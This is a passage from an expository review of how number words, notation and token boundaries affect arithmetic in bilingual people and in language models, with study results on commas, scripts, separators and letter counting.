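But some of the trouble with French sums over 70 could come from putting the answer into words rather than from the addition itself. In *Number transcoding in bilinguals*, Lachelin, van Rinsveld and colleagues (2022) had 99 people from the same school system read numbers aloud, without adding them. In French, they took longer to start saying numbers in the 70s, 80s and 90s than numbers in the 30s, 40s and 50s, by 188 to 282 milliseconds across the four age groups. In German, the difference was never more than 9 milliseconds. The French delay remained when the researchers compared only four-syllable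 number words, so longer words were not the whole cause.

### Bilinguals who speak Arabic and Hebrew

Arabic number words put the units before the tens, as German ones do, while Hebrew number words put the tens first. *Number word structure in first and second language influences arithmetic skills* (Prior, Katz and colleagues, 2015) tested 31 Arabic-speaking students who were fluent in Hebrew and 32 Hebrew-speaking students who knew no language that puts the units first. The students judged whether completed sums, such as 20 + 5 = 25 or 5 + 20 = 25, were correct.

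The Arabic speakers were more accurate with the units first when they heard the sums in Arabic, and with the tens first when they heard them in Hebrew. The order did not significantly affect their speed in either language. The accuracy result is good evidence that the words matter, but the words may have helped without making the addition easier. A listener can accept "five plus twenty equals five-and-twenty" without adding anything, because it repeats the same words in the same order.

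With written digits, which don't allow that shortcut, the Hebrew speakers were faster with 20 + 5 than with 5 + 20, and the Arabic speakers showed no such difference. Prior and colleagues suggest that using two languages with opposite orders made the bilinguals more flexible. This result is weaker evidence because it depends on comparing two groups and on finding no effect in one of them.

Hayek, Dorfberger and colleagues (2025), in *Transcoding number words to typed multi-digit numerals*, varied the order of number words within Arabic. Thirty-three Arabic speakers heard or read number words and typed the digits. Some numbers were in the standard order, as in "four hundred, three and fifty", and others were in an order that Arabic does not use, "four hundred, fifty and three". The participants typed faster from the non-standard order, whether they heard or read the words. The number of errors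 did not differ significantly between the two orders.

Familiarity would produce the opposite result, so this is strong evidence that inversion impairs performance in this task. Slow typing can't explain the result either, because the same people typed in both conditions, and they copied digits about as fast as a control group of 14 Hebrew speakers. But the sample was small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

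The two Arabic studies used different tasks, which may explain why they seem to disagree about which order is easier. Someone judging a spoken sum can work with the words as they come, while someone typing 453 has to enter the 5 before the 3. It makes sense that the standard order helps with the first task and hinders the second.

### Regular names for familiar numbers

An experiment with Dutch speakers shows why looking only at accuracy is risky. In Dutch, 49 is "nine and forty". In *Multiple number-naming associations*, Xenidou-Dervou, van Atteveldt and colleagues (2023) showed 58 adults a two-digit number while playing either a normal Dutch number name or an artificial one with the tens first. The adults had to decide whether the name and the digits meant the same number.

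With 49 on the screen, people were slower but more accurate when they heard the artificial "forty and nine" than when they heard the usual Dutch "nine and forty". Xenidou-Dervou and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the words being in the same order as the digits, but strange names may also make people more careful. When the name was wrong, the artificial "ninety and four" again produced slower and more accurate answers than the usual "four and ninety", even though the usual name now had its words in the same order as the digits on the screen. People were also no more accurate with the English "forty-nine", a normal name that puts the tens first, than with the usual Dutch name.

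Xenidou-Dervou and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that changed the order of the number words in spoken sums for both Chinese and German speakers. The Chinese speakers had more difficulty than the German speakers with inverted words, which put the units before the tens. The German speakers did no worse with the tens first than with their own order. They may have been used to hearing the tens first from English, as the Dutch participants were.

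Several researchers have tried teaching children regular number names. In one trial, English- and Spanish-speaking children in pre-kindergarten learned to count with names like "one-ten one" for 11 and "one-ten two" for 12. According to Göbel and colleagues, these children did significantly better in mathematics. A similar proposal is to say "one-ty one" and "one-ty two", to match "forty-one" and "forty-two".

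An experiment is in principle the best way to find out whether regular number words help children learn, because the researcher decides who learns which words. The evidence is still limited, and Göbel and colleagues call the results promising but ask for larger experiments that follow children for longer. New number names also tend to come with new lessons, so the control group needs lessons that are equally new but use the ordinary names. Children who learn the new names still hear "eleven" and "twelve" outside the lessons.

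### Learning a new notation

Adults can learn a new notation quickly. In *Learning number notations* (Weiers, Gilmore and Inglis, 2025), 204 adults learned base-3 numerals made of invented symbols. One group learned a place-value system, where each position is worth three times the one to its right instead of ten times. The other learned a sign-value system, which works like Roman numerals.

Participants were not told the rules of the number system. They watched the first 12 numerals go by in order 60 times, then picked the larger of two numerals 528 times. The test also included the next 12 numerals, which they had never seen. They were right 81% of the time on the numerals they had learned and 76% on the new ones, where guessing would give 50%. Memorising the first 12 numerals would not explain their accuracy on the new ones, so they must have learned something about how the system worked.

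It is less clear how much the participants learned. A longer numeral is always larger in a place-value system, so people can make some of the comparisons by counting symbols. The participants did no arithmetic, and all of them already knew one place-value system. Both notations used base 3, so the experiment can't show whether base 10 would have been easier, but it does allow a fair comparison of the two notations. Participants did better with the sign-value notation on both old and new numerals. This agrees with the earlier study by Krajcsi and Szabó, whose participants had the rules explained to them and got more than 95% correct.

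Computing students seem to find unfamiliar bases much harder. Herman, Zilles and Loui (2011), in *How do students misunderstand number representations?*, interviewed 26 undergraduates and gave a written test to another 700. They found widespread mistakes even among students who had passed a course on how computers are organised. The mistakes followed patterns:

- About 15% consistently answered as if the positions kept their decimal values in other bases. In the hexadecimal (base-16) number 2A, the 2 stands for two sixteens and A for ten, which makes 42. These students treated the 2 as two tens.
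- About 25% answered as if a number written in a larger base had to be larger. One student said this about 1.1 in binary and 1.5 in hexadecimal. The binary number is actually larger, because it equals 1.5 in decimal, while the hexadecimal one equals 1.3125.

The mistakes suggest that students' knowledge of decimal interferes. But the study did not set the same problems in different notations, so it can't show how much of the students' difficulty comes from the notation and how much from a poor grasp of place value in general.

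Göbel and colleagues offer two reasons why the students struggled but the adults with invented symbols did not. The students had to convert between bases, add and subtract, which is harder than picking the larger number. They also had to use familiar digits in a new way, which meant suppressing what they already knew about them. One could separate these explanations by giving people the same conversions and sums in familiar digits and in invented symbols, with the base held constant.

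### One number code or several

All these experiments bear on an old dispute about whether people turn every number into the same mental code before calculating. If they do, format should affect only how well they read a problem (r in the toy model), not how well they then solve it (c).

Michael McCloskey and colleagues proposed that people convert number words and digits into a single code, made of quantities of powers of ten. For example, 1989 becomes 1 × 10³, 9 × 10², 8 × 10¹ and 9 × 10⁰. In their theory, people calculate with these quantities and then convert the result into whatever form the answer needs.

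In Stanislas Dehaene's *triple-code model*, people represent numbers in three linked codes, as words, as written digits and as an approximate sense of size. They recall multiplication tables as words, do longer calculations with digits, and compare numbers using the sense of size.

Jamie Campbell's *encoding-complex view* also includes several codes, but they interact more freely. Practice strengthens the links between a task and the format a person usually uses for it, so language can affect any task, especially one presented in words.

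The theories make different predictions for the Basque experiments, in which people saw digits and didn't have to speak.

| Theory | Typing the answer to 20 + 15 or 25 + 10 | Choosing the larger of two numbers |
|---|---|---|
| McCloskey's abstract code | No effect of number words | No effect |
| Dehaene's triple code | No effect, unless people know the answer by heart | No effect |
| Campbell's encoding complex | Effect possible | Effect possible |

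The result for sums conflicts with McCloskey's theory. In his code, both sums combine two tens with one ten and leave five units, so neither should be easier. A defender could reply that the students silently named the numbers out of habit, which would mean that words can affect addition but not that addition needs them. Even so, the strict form of the theory can't explain the effect.

Dehaene's model can account for this result with an extra assumption. Basque speakers read 35 aloud as "twenty and fifteen", so after years of doing this they may remember the sum 20 + 15 instead of calculating it. Colomé and colleagues themselves considered this explanation, which is plausible but came after the result.

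Their third experiment tested the other column of the table. The Basque words for 42 and 53 both begin with "twice-twenty", while those for 52 and 63 begin differently. If Basque speakers compared the words, they should find the second pair easier. Neither the 24 Basque speakers nor the 24 Catalan speakers did. This slightly favours McCloskey and Dehaene over Campbell, whose view allows for an effect without requiring one and is therefore harder to test.

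The earlier evidence that German speakers give extra weight to the units when comparing written numbers supports the opposite conclusion. Lachelin and colleagues also mention a study that recorded the brain activity of Spanish-Basque bilinguals while they compared two-digit numbers. Their brain response to the distance between the numbers depended on the language in which they had learned mathematics. So language may influence comparison in ways that don't always show up in response times.

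The results from Luxembourg do less to settle the dispute because people answered aloud, and all three theories allow French number words to cause trouble when a person has to say them. Van Rinsveld and colleagues did find that accuracy fell more in French than in German when people heard the sums instead of seeing them. They argue that this rules out the idea that people calculated in German and only translated the answer. But the difference could also arise because French numbers are harder to understand by ear and keep in memory, which would leave the calculation itself unaffected.

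Training experiments are more useful here because the researchers choose the language in which people practise. Lachelin and colleagues describe one in which Russian-English bilinguals practised arithmetic problems in one language and did worse when they switched to the other, whether they had practised in their stronger language or their weaker one. German-French and German-English bilinguals showed the same kind of drop in performance in later experiments. If people had stored the answers in an abstract code, they should have been able to recall them equally well in both languages, apart from any general advantage of the stronger one. The drop is easier to explain if they stored at least some of what they learned in the words they practised with, as both Dehaene and Campbell would expect.

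## Same model, same digits, different token boundaries

Experiments on language models can isolate format even better than experiments on bilinguals. Researchers can give the same model the same digits twice and change only where the tokenizer splits them. The model's size, training and knowledge stay the same, so any difference in score must come from the split or from something else the researchers changed with it.

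### Where the chunks stop lining up

The tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, while commas force grouping from the right. For 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, grouping from the left gives 830|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 118|315|36, and grouping from the right gives 8|302|080 + 3|529|456 = 11|831|536. The difference might matter because the groups in the answer line up by place value with those in the numbers being added only when the digits are grouped from the right.

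| | Without commas | With commas |
|---|---|---|
| 8302080 | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| 3529456 | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| 11831536 | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

With commas, each chunk of the answer is the sum of the two chunks above it: 8 + 3 = 11, 302 + 529 = 831 and 080 + 456 = 536. Other sums may need a carry between chunks, but the chunks still line up.

Without commas, the first chunks count ten-thousands, and 830 + 352 = 1182. The middle chunks count tens, and 208 + 945 = 1153, so 153 stays in the middle and the carried 1 raises the first sum to 1183. The last chunks add up to 6. Writing 1183, 153 and 6 in a row gives the right answer, 11831536, but the tokenizer splits it into 118, 315 and 36. In 315, the 3 comes from the sum of the first chunks and the 15 from the sum of the middle ones. The boundaries shift because the answer has eight digits and the addends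 have seven. A seven-digit answer would be split in the same places as the addends.

Singh and Strouse gave the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 90 sums with addends of seven to nine digits, after eight solved examples in the same format. Writing the numbers with commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Both models are now outdated, but the follow-up tests are still a good example of how to track down a format effect.

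### Commas, extra tokens and the fourth digit

Familiarity with comma-separated numbers from training can't explain much of the gain from adding commas. To test this explanation, Singh and Strouse also tried spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs, as in 8#302#080. The choice of separator made little difference, even though people hardly ever write numbers with hash signs.

Separators also add tokens, and a model does some computation for every token, so the commas might have helped by giving it more computation. To test this, the researchers put commas where the default cuts already were, as in 830,208,0, and separately added spaces around the plus and equals signs. Neither change raised accuracy to the level of right-to-left grouping. The misplaced commas often lowered accuracy, and the model sometimes "corrected" a number by adding zeros to its last chunk.

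In a larger set of 1,300 sums, GPT-3.5 did about equally well with and without commas when the answer was as long as one of the addends. When the answer was longer than both, accuracy without commas fell to 8.25% (33 of 400 sums). In 365 of the 367 failures, the model got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The other two answers were invalid or had the wrong length.

In the sum above, the fourth digit is the 3 at the start of 315, where the answer's chunks combine digits from different columns. GPT-3.5 seems to have guessed it. Even when the model was right, its probabilities for the next token were spread almost as widely as in a blind guess among ten digits. Such a guess would be right 10% of the time, close to the observed 8.25%. The number of carries had no clear effect, although more carries make sums harder for people.

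However, mismatched chunks can't be the whole explanation. In 600 of the sums where the answer was as long as an addend, the two addends had different lengths, so their chunks did not line up. GPT-3.5 made only 56 errors across all the sums of that kind, so it must have solved at least 90% of these 600. Apparently it could add numbers with misaligned chunks when the answer's chunks matched those of one addend.

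The commas probably improved the model's chance of solving a problem (c in the toy model) rather than its chance of reading it (r), because a model that misread the addends would not keep getting the first three digits right and only the fourth wrong. Dividing one score by the other would therefore not give a ratio of reading chances.

GPT-3.5 also recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy by rewriting each sum with commas before answering, but only when the examples in the prompt included that step.

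### Changing the tokens but not the text

Singh and Strouse needed separators because OpenAI's interface accepted only text. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used open models in *Broken Tokens?*, so they could choose the tokens directly. They could feed 8492079913 to Llama-3.1-8B as 849 · 207 · 991 · 3, the model's default tokenization, or as 8 · 492 · 079 · 913, without adding commas.

They also tried *character-level tokenization*, which makes every character a separate token, on three tasks that seem to depend on spelling or symbols. The table shows the percentage of answers Llama-3.1-8B got right.

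| Task | Alternative cuts | Default | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | Threes from the right | 36.5 | 70.2 |
| Counting a letter in a word | Single characters | 66.5 | 73.5 |
| Finding words with given initials | Single characters | 49.7 | 57.4 |
| Choosing the right description of some code | Single characters | 68.6 | 82.9 |

The arithmetic result isolates the effect of token boundaries especially well. A ten-digit number takes four tokens either way, so the model had no extra tokens to compute with. The prompt also restricted the output to the result, so the model had no room to rewrite the sum. On the other three tasks, single characters made the input longer, so extra computation might have contributed.

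The scores rose even though the model had not trained on these alternative token boundaries, and unfamiliar input should make a task harder. Arabic speakers similarly typed numbers faster when the number words came in an order that Arabic does not use. In both cases, the benefit of the new format must have outweighed its unfamiliarity.

### Why most benchmarks survive a different split

Zheng and colleagues also ran three models on 20 ordinary benchmarks after randomly splitting the prompts into smaller tokens. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its default performance on average, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. When each character was its own token, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%, respectively. Performance generally fell as the tokens got smaller.

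Token boundaries affect arithmetic more than they affect most benchmark questions. Most questions depend on which words the text contains, and a model can recognise a word from its pieces. To say what natural gas is, a model needs to recognise "gas" but doesn't need to know that its second letter is "a". An addition problem depends on the place value of every digit, so it matters whether a chunk counts thousands or ten-thousands.

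*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) provides direct evidence that models put words back together. The researchers gave three models text split into single characters and found signs of the original word tokens in the models' internal states. When they removed these signs from the early layers, the models answered fewer questions correctly, so the models were using the rebuilt words.

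Word rebuilding doesn't explain why some models are more robust than others. On a set of easy science questions, Qwen2.5-7B rebuilt 54% of the words and lost 2.3 points when the input was split into single characters, while Llama-3.2-3B rebuilt 70% and lost 35.8. Yang and colleagues found that early rebuilding correlated with robustness within a family of models, but they could not explain the differences between families.

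The alternative token boundaries for arithmetic were also chosen to fit the task, unlike the random ones. Random boundaries lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, from 82.0% to 70.3%. A model can still do better at arithmetic when boundaries are placed where the thousands separators would go.

The averages also make the models look somewhat more robust than they are, because a score on a multiple-choice test includes lucky guesses. In Winograd, one of the benchmarks, the model must choose which of two things a pronoun refers to. Random cuts lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's score there from 72.4% to 55.6%. That counts as keeping 77% of its performance, although random guessing would score 50%.

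Much of the robustness comes from training models to follow instructions. Zheng and colleagues found that when prompts were split into single characters, models without this training produced garbled text, with words like "Yoou" and "haviin". Yet Llama-3.1-8B could repeat a word correctly from its separate characters about 91% of the time before this training and 92% after. Before this training, the model apparently recognised the words but treated the odd tokens as misspellings and imitated them. A tester who saw only its answers might think it had not understood the question.

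### What a fixed model cannot tell us

Re-splitting the input shows that token boundaries cause some of a model's successes and failures, but not what the model would have learned if it had been trained with another tokenizer. Llama-3.1-8B learned arithmetic from numbers cut from the left. If it had trained on numbers cut from the right, it might do better than 70.2%, since those cuts would be familiar. A model trained on single digits might learn a different method.

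The test also changed only the input. Even when Zheng and colleagues split the prompt in an unusual way, the models generally wrote their answers in default tokens. A different tokenizer would also change what a model has to produce at each step. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) found that this change in output was what mattered in small models trained from scratch.

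Singh and Strouse say the "gold experiment" would be to train the same kind of model on the same data with several ways of splitting numbers into tokens. They point out that even this would be hard to make fair. Three-digit tokens encode the same text in fewer tokens, so if two models train on the same number of tokens, the one with three-digit tokens sees more text.

### Counting letters

Miscounting the r's in "strawberry" is the best-known failure that people blame on tokens. A model that receives a whole word as one token has no separate input for each letter. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 1,001 words that are single tokens by default. Splitting the words into letters raised accuracy by seven points, but Llama-3.1-8B still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong, so the lack of separate letters was only part of the problem.

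Models also carry some information about the letters in a word. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) trained simple classifiers to read spelling from the internal states of 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In all 16, the states at the word itself contained information about its first, last and most frequent letters. About 70% of this information was already in the token's vector before the model processed the token.

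Larger models did not reliably store more spelling information with the word. But when the prompt asked about a letter, information about the answer built up in the later layers, and this effect grew with model size. So larger models may be better at retrieving the spelling when a prompt asks for it. Acharya and colleagues did not test whether the models used this information to answer, and they leave open what causes the buildup.

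*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that small models from the Llama-3.2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families scored close to 33% on letter counting, the accuracy expected from random answers. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always gave the same number, usually 1, so they would have looked excellent at counting on a test where the target letter appeared only once in each word.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on a related task, counting all the characters in a word. Without written reasoning, accuracy was 97.7% for English words of one token and 46.2% for those of six or more. This comparison exaggerates the effect of tokenization, because words with more tokens are usually longer, so their characters would be harder to count anyway.

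Random strings help to separate the two explanations. Larni and colleagues generated random strings with the same range of lengths as the English words. Tokenizers cut these strings into smaller pieces (1.9 characters per token, against 3.2 for English), so each token hides fewer letters from the model. Across the whole benchmark, random input was easier than English in 23 of the 25 comparisons that showed a significant difference. If length or unfamiliarity were the main problem, random strings should not have been easier.

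Tokens may matter less in other spelling tasks. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often models found words that met spelling constraints. Word length explained most of the difficulty, and the number of tokens had only a secondary effect. Neither this analysis nor the one in *SyntaxBench* split the same word in different ways, so the seven-point gain from re-splitting is a more direct estimate of the effect of token boundaries, although it comes from one model.

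### Robustness in other languages

Most of this evidence comes from English, which is common in the text used to build tokenizers. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, July 2026) extended the test to 27 languages and six tasks. Compared with the default splits, random splits cost Llama-3.1-8B an average of 23.7% of its score, while Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. Llama's loss is about twice what Zheng and colleagues found in English, though the tasks differed.

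Random splits usually make the input longer, so Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one test using only splits with nearly the same number of tokens as the default. The table shows the percentage of translated science questions answered correctly when the alternative split was at most 5% longer than the default.

| Language | Default | Alternative of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.0 | 87.9 |
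| French | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Spanish | 83.5 | 82.0 |
| Arabic | 78.3 | 73.0 |
| Hungarian | 78.9 | 71.1 |

Moving the boundaries made almost no difference in English or French but lowered the Hungarian score by nearly eight points. A tester who checked only English might conclude that the model didn't depend on its default boundaries.

Ghosh and Jyothi report that scores tended to fall more in languages whose words the tokenizer normally splits into more pieces. They did not isolate the cause. These languages often also have less training text, so the models may be less proficient in them.

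A small drop can also be misleading. Qwen's tokenizer already splits Gujarati into almost single characters, so few other splits are possible. Random splits lowered Qwen3-8B's score in Gujarati only from 54.3% to 52.6%, while Gemma-3-12B, whose tokenizer allows many more splits, fell from 60.8% to 56.6%. Ghosh and Jyothi left Gujarati and eight similar languages out of their main comparison for this reason. If the default splits limit a model's performance in such a language, the test includes few alternatives that could improve it.

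Training on varied splits has so far raised scores more than it has narrowed the gap between default and random splits. Ghosh and Jyothi trained Qwen3-8B further on English questions, each split into tokens in up to 30 ways. In the best version, average accuracy across languages rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with default splits and from 71.8% to 74.8% with random splits. They call this an effective remedy, but the relative loss from random splits stayed at about 8.6%.

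### How far scale, reasoning and tools have closed the gaps

Larger models generally depend less on their default token boundaries. When Singh and Strouse tested later OpenAI models, the effect of commas was weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 but stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo, which they presumed to be smaller. Ghosh and Jyothi compared three sizes of Qwen3. On mathematics problems in several languages, random splits lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 21.1% and the 14-billion-parameter model's by 16.2%.

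Commas already made less difference to the leading models of 2024. Buckley (2024) gave several models 300 sums each, with addends between one million and 999,999,999. Adding commas raised accuracy from 94% to 98.3% for GPT-4o, from 68% to 98% for Llama-3-70B, and from 50.3% to 97% for GPT-3.5. If he drew the addends uniformly from that range, about half of the answers had ten digits, so GPT-3.5's score without commas is what we would expect from a model that fails mainly when the answer is longer than the addends.

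Developers can also change the default. Buckley asked Anthropic's Claude 3 models to copy "1000" and limited the reply to two tokens. The reply was "1", so he inferred that their tokenizer splits the number from the right, as 1 · 000. The small Claude 3 Haiku got 99% of the shorter sums right without commas, more than any competitor he tested. Splitting from the right probably helped, but Anthropic may have changed other parts of the training too.

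Token boundaries still affected arithmetic in models from 2025. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked seven systems to add pairs of equally long numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, but GPT-5 did noticeably better when the length was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer can split such numbers evenly into three-digit chunks. This comparison uses different sums at each length, so it is less direct than re-splitting the same digits, but it is hard to think of another reason why 60-digit numbers should be easier to add than 59-digit ones.

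Many of the mistakes were *misalignments*, in which the model seems to have shifted one number before adding. For example, shifting the first number in 555555 + 123456 by one place gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006 instead of 679011. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which have tokens of up to three digits, most often shifted by three places, the length of a full token. Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3, which have single-digit tokens, typically shifted by one.

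Single-digit tokens don't solve the problem, though. Bie and colleagues found that models with single-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors overall, perhaps because there are more tokens to align. Adding commas has also become a less reliable fix. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) reports that commas give some newer models similar or better accuracy, but that Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on sums with formatted numbers.

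Letting a model reason in writing before it answers helps with some of these tasks. In the character-counting test by Larni and colleagues, accuracy on words with six or more tokens was 75% with reasoning and 46.2% without. Accuracy on one-token words was 100% with reasoning, so about half of the gap between the two groups remained. Accuracy also rose with model size. With four examples in the prompt, it was 69.8% for the Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters and 95.8% for the one with 27 billion.

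But reasoning did not always help. It raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognising palindromic words from 91.9% to 95.5% when the prompt had no examples. With four examples, it lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 88.6%, mostly because the model rejected more real palindromes. None of the models could reliably copy the characters between two numbered positions in a text of a few hundred words. With four examples, the best model succeeded 6.75% of the time.

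Tools come closest to removing the problem for arithmetic. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it usually added the numbers with a short Python script, and it was the only system whose accuracy did not fall far below 100% on long numbers. Python adds the digits correctly however the tokenizer splits them. The remaining errors occurred when the model did not use the tool or miscopied its result.

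## Same model, same problem, different notation

A tester can move token boundaries without changing the text, or can change the symbols themselves, for example by writing 1729 in Devanagari digits as १७२९. When the same model is given both versions, its training and the problem stay the same. But a new notation usually changes at once how many tokens the problem takes, how often the model saw such text in training, and how much of the problem's structure is visible.

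### Arithmetic in 21 scripts

In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) wrote 336 arithmetic problems in standard digits and in 20 other scripts, ranging from Bengali and Thai to rare ones such as Osmanya, a script for Somali. The problems covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with numbers of four to eight digits. The four large models in the study were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.3-70B, all no longer current. Their accuracy fell by about 66 to 87% on average outside standard digits, depending on the model.

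The models could usually read the digits. In a separate test, they were asked to convert ten numbers from each of the 20 scripts into standard digits. None of the four models made a mistake in ten of the scripts, including Bengali, Tamil and Thai. In Balinese and N'Ko, every model converted at least 97% of the numbers correctly, yet arithmetic scores in these two scripts were so often zero that Reddy and colleagues left both out of their statistical analysis.

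This is hard to explain if format affects only reading (r in the toy model). A model that reads each number correctly 97% of the time reads both numbers in a problem correctly about 94% of the time, so misreading would lower its score by about 6%. Reading may be less reliable during a calculation than in a translation exercise, but it would have to be far less reliable to explain scores near zero.

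The rest of the loss may not come from the calculation, because the models also had to write the answer in the script of the question. The translation test only went from other scripts into standard digits, so it didn't measure how well a model writes Balinese digits when it already knows the number. The researchers sampled tokens somewhat randomly because tokens for rare digits seldom come up. This makes rare digits more likely, but it can also put a wrong digit into a long number. Accepting answers in standard digits as well would have helped separate calculation mistakes from writing mistakes.

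The prompt also told the models to reply with the answer only, which discouraged them from first writing the numbers out in standard digits. Reddy and colleagues deliberately left out step-by-step prompts and tools to see how the script affected models given as little help as possible. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what the models could do with better elicitation, meaning more effort from testers to bring out the models' best performance.

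### Turning the regression into odds

Reddy and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a problem mattered. It predicts the *odds* of a correct answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. An accuracy of 90% means odds of 9. In the regression, the natural logarithm of the odds is a sum:

log odds = baseline + script + prompt + operation − 0.027 × digits − 0.198 × tokens per digit,

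plus an adjustment for each model and each problem. Adding to a logarithm multiplies the original number, so a coefficient *b* multiplies the odds by e^*b*. One more token per digit, for example, multiplies the odds by e^−0.198, or 0.82.

The table applies some of the script coefficients to an imaginary model that gets 90% of problems right in standard digits. The last column adds the effect of the most helpful prompt, which listed the standard digit for each symbol and was written in a language that uses the script. Its coefficient of +0.581 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.79.

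| Script | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | Accuracy | Accuracy with digit list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perso-Arabic | −1.287 | 0.28 | 71% | 82% |
| Devanagari | −1.995 | 0.14 | 55% | 69% |
| Odia | −2.630 | 0.07 | 39% | 54% |
| Tamil | −3.406 | 0.03 | 23% | 35% |
| Chinese | −3.544 | 0.03 | 21% | 32% |

Each of the 15 scripts in the regression lowered the odds more than switching from addition to multiplication did (coefficient −1.136).

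Reddy and colleagues write that better prompts "can greatly narrow this gap". That is fair for Perso-Arabic digits, where the digit list recovers about ten of the 19 lost points. For Odia, which has the median coefficient, it recovers only 14 of 51 points, and for Chinese 11 of 69. The true gap is probably larger, because the regression leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro and five scripts in which scores were often zero. The regression also assumes the list helps equally in every script.

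Other prompts helped less. Naming the script made no noticeable difference. Translating only the problem into a language that uses the script multiplied the odds by 1.45, and translating the whole prompt multiplied them by 1.27. The paper also concludes that worked examples help models adapt to unfamiliar scripts, but the researchers tried them only in their experiment on separators.

Token count seems to explain a fairly small part of the script effect. Going from one token for three digits to three tokens for one digit would multiply the odds by 0.59, a smaller reduction than for any script in the regression. However, digits from the same script tend to take similar numbers of tokens, and the data cover only three models, so the regression may not separate the effects of token count and script very well.

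The results only partly fit an explanation based on familiarity. In samples from four public collections of training text, 72.4% of digits were standard. Perso-Arabic (12.2%) and Devanagari (9.1%) digits were the next most common and had the smallest penalties. But only 0.2% of digits were Kannada, and their coefficient of −2.02 was almost the same as Devanagari's.

The other scripts replace the ten standard digits one for one with new symbols. The Chinese problems used number words, with separate characters for hundred, thousand and ten thousand, so the Chinese result reflects a change in how place value is written as well as a change of digits.

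### Commas, full stops and spaces

In a second experiment, Reddy and colleagues kept the standard digits and changed only the punctuation, using six conventions from different parts of the world. The last column shows the odds of a correct answer compared with the first convention, again from a regression without Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Separators | Example | Relative odds |
|---|---|---|
| Commas for thousands, point for decimals | 922,436.38 | 1 |
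| Thin space, point | 922 436.38 | 0.37 |
| Apostrophe, comma | 922'436,38 | 0.28 |
| Indian grouping, point | 9,22,436.38 | 0.26 |
| Thin space, comma | 922 436,38 | 0.23 |
| Full stops, comma | 922.436,38 | 0.10 |

Separators generally had smaller effects than scripts. When the researchers accepted answers in any format, models other than Gemini mostly handled numbers with separators about as well as numbers without them.

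The last convention did worst, perhaps because it can be ambiguous. In 922.436,38 + 4.359, the second number means 4359, but an American reader would take it for a little over four. Only the comma in the first number shows which reading is right. Reddy and colleagues suggest another reason, that strings like these in training text often come from internet addresses rather than arithmetic.

Requiring the answer in the same format as the question multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.45 compared with accepting any format. The researchers say that naming the separators in the prompt brought "only marginal gains", but the regression suggests that it roughly doubled the odds under the same requirement. Two worked examples raised the odds to about 12 times what they were without help. The examples showed the models both how to read the numbers and how to write the answer, so we can't tell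 which of the two had been the problem.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results are only partly explained. It did worst of the four models on unfamiliar scripts, although it could translate most of them, and it also did poorly on formatted numbers. It was the only model to receive each digit as a separate token, and its tokenizer split the thin space into three more tokens. Reddy and colleagues think this tokenization contributed but cannot be the whole explanation. Worked examples removed almost all of the model's formatting errors and left mainly arithmetic ones, so failure to follow the required format was also part of the problem.

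### Number words with hidden operations

Number words can involve unstated arithmetic that isn't needed to read digits. "Twenty-three" means 20 + 3 and "five hundred" means 5 × 100, but neither phrase contains a word for the operation. Other languages combine numbers in less obvious ways. The Bengali word for 29 means 30 − 1, and in Birom, a Nigerian language, 29 is expressed as 2 × 12 + 5.

Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, tested whether hidden operations make number puzzles harder for models. They took ten puzzles from linguistics competitions for school students, each about a different language. One such puzzle is about Drehu, which people speak in New Caledonia:

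- "lueatr nge lue" is 42, or 2 × 20 + 2
- "lueatr nge luepi" is 50, or 2 × 20 + 2 × 5
- "lueatr nge luako" is 52, or 2 × 20 + 2 + 10.

A solver has to discover that the ending "-pi" multiplies by five while "-ko" adds ten.

To control for tokenization and for knowledge of the languages, the researchers replaced the parts of each number word with single letters or invented words and put spaces between them. They then wrote each puzzle in four ways. The first left the operation hidden, as in "A B". The second used a familiar symbol, as in "A + B", the third an unfamiliar symbol, and the fourth an invented word. They ran each version five times on two models, OpenAI's o1-mini and a small DeepSeek model.

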